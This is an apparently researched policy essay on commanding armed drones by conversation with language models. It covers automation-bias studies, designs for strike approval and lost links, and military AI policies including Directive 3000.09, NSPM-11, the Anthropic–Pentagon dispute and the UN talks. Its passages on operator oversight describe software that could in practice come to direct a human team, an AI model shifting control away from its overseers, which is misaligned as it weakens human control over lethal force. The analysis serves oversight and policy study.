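There is little evidence that machines can take a subordinate's place. In 2020 Bunker assessed whether machines can meet the principles of shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, and answered "yes and no". *Meaningful Human Command* changes all four answers to "yes", with qualifications on two, and cites the evacuation story as a basis. The vehicle in that story understands its orders, but the story is invented, so it is not evidence that a real vehicle would. The paper also acknowledges that researchers who study human-robot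 teams have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding.

### Understanding, refusal and punishment

A sergeant who receives the fuel-truck order can do several things that a drone can do only in part or not at all. First, the sergeant can understand what the officer left unsaid, which the models in *MA-Bench* were weak at.

A sergeant can also refuse. Soldiers must disobey an order that is clearly criminal, and some hesitate over lawful ones. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that empathy can act as a check on killing, but only if people control whom to target and when to fire. Massacres show that this check often fails. Software can enforce a stated limit more dependably, but it blocks only what someone thought of beforehand. If a fuel truck drives out from behind the ridge with children sitting on the tank, a sergeant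 would probably hold fire even though the order doesn't mention them. The strike clause in the fuel-truck formula would let the attack go ahead if the person approving it didn't notice the children.

A drone also can't be punished, so the threat of punishment can't make it check before exceeding a limit, as it can with a sergeant. *Meaningful Human Command* correctly replies that a chain of responsibility always exists because people always decide to deploy a system, but this doesn't settle who in the chain was at fault. International criminal law can hold commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone commits no crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the officer was personally at fault in giving the order.

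The paper accepts that mutual trust, another principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle, but the vehicle can't have confidence in the commander. The comparison with command is therefore useful for deciding what an order should contain, including what the vehicle should do when contact fails, but it is a poor reason to give a machine as much discretion as a sergeant.

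### The case for talking to drones

Conversation could still give an operator more control than the alternatives. Officers already give orders in sentences, and under fire, saying a sentence is easier than using a menu. An operator who notices a mistake can say "stop". Software that replies can also prompt the operator to specify which of two ridges they mean, which a joystick can't do, and report that a drone is low on fuel before the operator thinks to check.

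Giving orders by speech might also reduce the operator's workload. Krishnan and Ting note that units fighting with drones usually need one operator per drone in sustained operations, because flying and watching several at once is too much for one person. Orders in their select-then-speak design leave out the mechanics of flying but are specific enough for someone to log and check.

The tests described earlier only partly support the idea that an operator who commands by conversation keeps control. Agents seldom asked about gaps in their instructions, and the model that Ameri and colleagues tried sometimes confused "abort" with "suspend", so an emergency recall shouldn't depend on speech. A physical button is quicker and can't be misinterpreted.

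There is better evidence that one person can direct a large group of robots by means other than conversation. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied a commander in a field exercise run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander completed the missions, but the estimated workload often exceeded the threshold for overload. Data from a single trained commander can't show how an average officer would cope.

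A common rule of thumb in robotics explains why speech may help less than it seems to. If a vehicle can work alone for a time N before it needs attention, and each interaction takes a time I, one person can handle at most

N / I + 1

vehicles. If a drone can search for four minutes by itself and a new order takes 30 seconds, the limit is nine drones. Speaking might cut those 30 seconds to ten and raise the limit to 25. But if the officer needs two minutes to study the video of a truck and decide whether to attack it, the limit falls to three, and giving orders faster doesn't change that. The rule also assumes that the requests arrive evenly spaced. Drones that reach the far side of a ridge together may all find trucks in the same minute.

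### Why people accept a machine's answer

Fluent replies can make an operator too confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. They overestimated less when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was. An operator's console could do the same. When the model is unsure, "possible fuel truck, poor view" would be a better report than a confident paragraph about the shape of the tank.

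Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested it on a task close to commanding a weapon by conversation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants controlling a simulated armed drone briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and had to say which it showed. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

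The participants answered before the robot did, so asking operators to judge first may not be enough to keep them from being swayed. The participants weren't trained officers, though, and the task was designed to leave them unsure. An officer with a sharp, steady picture of a truck should be harder to sway, but one looking at a few dozen pixels at dusk is in much the same position as the participants.

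How much people trust AI advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

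Automation bias could greatly increase the number of wrong strikes. In the earlier example with 200 vehicles, the detector flagged an average of 4.5 fuel trucks and 5.9 other vehicles. Suppose an operator has to approve each strike and approves all those on the flagged fuel trucks. If the operator rejects 90% of the others, about 0.6 wrong strikes go ahead. If automation bias reduces that rate to 50%, about three do. The console and the approval rule are the same in both cases, so an inspector would need to measure how often real operators reject wrong targets.

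A short order can hide another kind of mistake. The software or its developers decide whatever the officer's 20 words leave out, and a fluent "Understood" hides those choices from the operator, who then has no reason to question them.

Control can also shift from the operator to the software. *Meaningful Human Command* cites a finding by Lushenko and Sparrow that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the robots than in teams where the machine gave direction. If software proposes every plan and every target and a person nearly always agrees, the person formally directs the team, but the machine could come to direct it in practice.

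### Four ways to give the fuel-truck order

Designers can combine speech with other controls, and the combination largely determines what the operator knows when a drone strikes.

| Design | The operator approves | What the operator knows at the moment of a strike | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select on a screen, then speak | Particular trucks | Which trucks, and how they looked when selected | Drones may pursue the selected trucks but no others |
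| Read the plan back | A kind of target, the means and the limits | The rule the drones are following, but not necessarily which vehicle they are hitting | Drones continue or stop, as the plan states |
| Confirm every strike | One vehicle at a time | What the picture showed seconds earlier | No new strikes |
| Approve an area and a time | A kind of target, a box on the map and a deadline | That a strike could happen there, but perhaps not that one is happening | Drones continue until the deadline |

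**Selecting and then speaking** suits an officer who already has pictures of the targets. Suppose one drone flies over the ridge and sends back video, and the officer circles three trucks and says, "Stop these before the bridge." The circles show which trucks "these" means, and the words supply the purpose. But if the armed drones need ten minutes to arrive, the officer's information will be ten minutes old by then. A driver may have picked up a family from the village, or the tracking software may have switched to the truck behind. The design offers much less before anyone has seen the trucks, because the officer can select only the drones.

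**Reading the plan back** works before the trucks are in view. The software should give what armies call a back-brief, in which subordinates explain how they intend to carry out an order rather than just repeat it. If the software states the kind of truck, the deadline and the distance from the village, the officer can correct choices they would otherwise not see.

Showing two or three plans with different risks, as the vehicle in the evacuation story did, lets the officer compare them. It may also counter the tendency Siu and colleagues found for people checking formulas to approve them. But a good plan contains no information about the particular truck a drone finds an hour later.

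Confirming every strike gives the operator the most recent information, if the screen shows the video and the surroundings as well as a label. However, this design is also the most vulnerable to automation bias and overload. Trainers could mix known civilian vehicles into simulated missions, record how many each operator approves, and use the results to limit how many drones that operator may supervise. Commanders in the Swarm Forge trial refused to attack the civilian pickups, so confirmation can work, but pickups outside the designated area are easier to reject than a water tanker behind the ridge.

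**Approving an area and a time** demands the least of the operator during the mission and still works under jamming. Article 36 argued in its paper on target profiles that rules should require control over the time, duration and location of any use, and this design provides it. The operator knows the area, the time limit and the test results for the phrase "fuel tanker", but if the link is down, may learn of a strike only by seeing smoke. The design is easiest to defend for a small, well-watched area and a few minutes, and hardest to defend for a road that villagers also use.

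For an attack beside a village, the best arrangement would probably combine three of these designs. The officer gives the order aloud and checks the plan, including the box and the deadline. A drone then searches and sends back pictures, and the officer confirms each truck shortly before the strike. If the link fails, the drones may keep searching but may not attack anything new. Some trucks will then reach the bridge, and a commander whose troops are waiting on the other side could reasonably find that unacceptable. In open desert with no civilians nearby, approving an area and a time might be enough.

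Whichever design an army chooses, a lost link ends the conversation, and the operator may not notice. The 2014 drone console that Krishnan and Ting are now redesigning couldn't detect a crash, so it kept showing a fallen drone at its last known position indefinitely. Conversational software could make the same error by reporting, from old data, that all drones are holding. For this reason, the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drones required a realistic display of communications. Each reply should include the age of its information and whether the drone has acknowledged the last order, because an officer who has just said "stop" needs to know whether any drone received it.

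## What do military AI policies say about generative models?

The Pentagon wrote the contest's rules, so it could demand a realistic display of communications from the contestants. It would need a policy to require the same display on every armed drone. Governments, alliances and AI companies have written many policies on military AI since 2023, but few of them are binding, apply to weapons and also cover generative models (foundation models that produce text, code or images).

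### Three signatures, twice

The latest public version of Directive 3000.09 doesn't mention generative models, but its rules apply whatever kind of software selects the target. It was issued in January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Horowitz calling the update "not a major policy change". The Pentagon has to renew, change or cancel its directives every ten years, and this one dated from 2012. Lawfare points out that the new version, unlike the old one, refers to AI directly and distinguishes it from autonomy.

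The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need.

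Drones sent to find fuel trucks that nobody has seen yet would normally need these approvals. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets, the officials must review it again. They can compare the old and new target lists if the weapon has fixed target classes, but a weapon that accepts any phrase has no such list. Its maker could argue that the intended targets never change, even if an update makes "fuel truck" match many other kinds of truck.

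The directive doesn't ban any weapon, contrary to a common belief. Horowitz said so in 2023 and added that it doesn't cover science and technology work. According to Breaking Defense, that work includes laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. The early rounds of the orchestrator contest could well fall under this exception. Outsiders can't easily tell when an experiment has become a development programme that needs approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

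### From a study group to "any lawful use"

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study the uses and risks of generative AI. The task force set no limits on weapons. In December 2024, the Pentagon closed it and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with about $100 million for pilot projects. The cell's areas included finance, command and control, weapons testing and autonomous systems. This brought generative AI and drones into one programme, but the cell's role was to fund projects, not to regulate them.

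President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024. It covered AI models across national security work and asked agencies to protect human rights, privacy and safety when using them. A companion framework banned a few uses outright, such as taking humans out of the decisions by which a president starts or ends the use of nuclear weapons. The framework did not ban the use of language models in conventional weapons.

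In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. It is available to about three million people, but it is an office tool. An officer could use it to draft the fuel-truck order but not to send the order to a drone.

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 covers both generative models and weapons. It binds the department, but its purpose is to speed up the department's use of AI. It launched Swarm Forge and a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is very little time to repeat a weapons review, although the deadline makes more sense for chatbots than for software that controls armed drones.

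Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A company that accepts this language can't add restrictions beyond those in the law. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 specifically forbids using a language model to choose targets, so under such a contract the Pentagon decides whether to do so.

### A revision due by September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to adopt AI faster and adapt commercial and open-source technology, while keeping fielded systems robust, steerable and controllable and people accountable for them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memo revoked some of Biden's restrictions.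 EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memo "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised version seems to be public, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 text.

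A yearly review makes sense because the 2023 text predates Fury, the orchestrator contest and most of the models in them. But Senator Gallego (2026) worries about what a fast revision might remove, and asks in a letter to Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. Officials could meet both concerns by revising the text quickly and leaving the testing requirements alone.

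CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes that the Pentagon treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. An orchestrator on a laptop would then clearly need approval along with the drones it commands. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for only updating the existing definitions. For weapons that take orders in words, it would help a good deal to add one sentence stating whether an operator who types "fuel trucks" has selected a "specific target group".

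The Pentagon is reorganising to field more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for autonomous weapons should be operating by 1 October 2027. The command's mission statement concerns large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and doesn't mention how people will give them orders. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also approved such procedures, in force since 8 September. They cover the use of models to write software but not to interpret orders.

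### Britain, NATO and four countries with little on paper

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. Ministry staff must follow the rules, which cover AI in general, including in weapons. According to The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, the standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight", and a wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate human involvement. What these standards require in practice depends largely on who decides what is appropriate.

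NATO adopted principles for military AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of advances in generative AI. The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They are political commitments, and NATO can't reject a member's weapon for falling short of them.

China has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them after launch and that they learn by themselves beyond what people expect. A drone that its operators could recall would not match that description, whatever model interpreted its orders. China's 2023 civilian regulations on generative AI apply to services for the public, not to software that an army builds for itself.

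Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Israel's defence ministry opened an office for AI and autonomy in January 2025 but hasn't published rules for language models in weapons. Ukraine's digital ministry left defence out of the AI regulation it outlined in a 2024 white paper. These countries may have stricter or looser internal rules that outsiders don't know about.

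| Document | AI it covers | Does it reach weapons? | Who has to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Any software that makes a weapon autonomous | Yes | The Pentagon |
| Task Force Lima, 2023–2024 | Generative AI | It set no rules for them | Nobody |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Commercial models and agents, among others | Yes, mainly to speed up their use | The Pentagon |
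| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI in national security | Yes, through the order to revise the directive | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts |
| JSP 936, 2024 | AI in general | Yes | Britain's Ministry of Defence |
| NATO strategy, 2024 | AI in general, with generative AI mentioned | Yes, as principles | Allies, as a political commitment |

### What the companies allow

Companies have set some of the few explicit limits on language models in weapons, but they can drop them at any time. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. A system that destroys drones still seems to be a weapon, even though its targets are machines rather than people.

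Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, after employees protested against its work on drone video for the Pentagon. It dropped the promise in February 2025, but a year later it pulled out of the orchestrator contest. A company can therefore refuse work that its published rules no longer exclude. It can also delete a rule and take the work that the rule excluded, because nobody outside the company can hold it to the promise.

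Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military work without permission. Anyone can download Llama, and Meta can't take back a copy. A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least cut users off, as Anthropic did with the Russian developers of the drone swarm.

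### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial language model that the US government cleared for classified networks. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) traces the break between the company and the government to February 2026, when Anthropic questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions.

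Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The company had entered the orchestrator contest with a proposal that left targeting to people.

Bloomberg reported that on 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors and their partners from commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in two parallel lawsuits. In March a judge granted it a preliminary injunction, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood.

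OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and said its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's. The contract language it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by relaxing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, without amending the contract.

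The government has a serious argument that company executives, unlike elected leaders, don't answer to voters for how the country fights. The Pentagon's technology chief called it undemocratic for Anthropic to restrict lawful military use. A commander whose drones depend on a supplier's model also needs to know that the supplier won't change the model or switch it off during an operation, and lawyers who review weapons don't want unannounced updates.

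However, a contract can settle the practical worry about who controls updates by freezing the version. That worry doesn't show that a company that openly states its conditions before signing is a security threat. The government could have bought from someone else, which it did anyway.

Trump turned the dispute into general policy with NSPM-11. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Constantin reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026) that the memo also bars companies from disabling models already in use. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg that the memo came too late to affect the lawsuits but could give the administration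 a second chance if it lost them. The memo allows waivers for pressing needs, and the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The courts then reached opposite results on two designations that the government had made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one unconstitutional because it punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

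By the majority's reasoning, almost any company that updates its own model could be a risk, including those the Pentagon now relies on. But the judges were deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier, not whether a language model may select targets.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Geneva expert group finished its elements as the Pentagon's 90 days were running out, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September. It had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, In den Bosch, later called the result "monumental". According to the United Nations transcript of the same meeting, Austria's delegate said it was well below expectations because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The elements are not binding, and the group's mandate was to write them without prejudging what kind of instrument they might become. The group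 recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse them and decide how to continue.

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the text. By November, nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules, according to Ziegler. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. About a dozen states and the ICRC wanted to finish them within a year.

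The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites Politico and NPR reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". In September, China had said only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Earlier that month, the campaign group Lex International had also listed India among the main opponents, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

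Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International and favours a treaty, followed the last night of the talks closely. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) says that supporters gave up one phrase after another. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

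The conference ended on 21 November with that wording. Governments will develop an instrument by consensus, and the experts will report in 2028. According to Politico, the decision neither mentions nor excludes a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told ABC News that it was a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might view it less favorably. Switzerland's foreign ministry also welcomed it as progress. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

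Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. No opponent could veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but Russia has already called other forums counterproductive and would probably stay out, as might the United States and Israel. A treaty without them could still set standards for its members' weapons and for the companies that supply them, but it would not apply to several of the armies most likely to use these weapons soon.

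The provisions that the chair and delegates discussed in public do not name language models, and neither does the November mandate as journalists have reported it. The chair wanted a characterization that would "withstand the test of time", and a Russian strike in July shows why that was sensible. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that operators programmed an experimental drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone flew with no link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Nothing in this account suggests that a language model was involved, so rules written only for language models might not have covered the strike.

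Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the elements give no responsibility to the technology companies that build such systems. Any limit that OpenAI or Anthropic places on its models therefore remains a matter between the company and its customers. In the United States, NSPM-11 directs the largest of those customers to refuse such limits.
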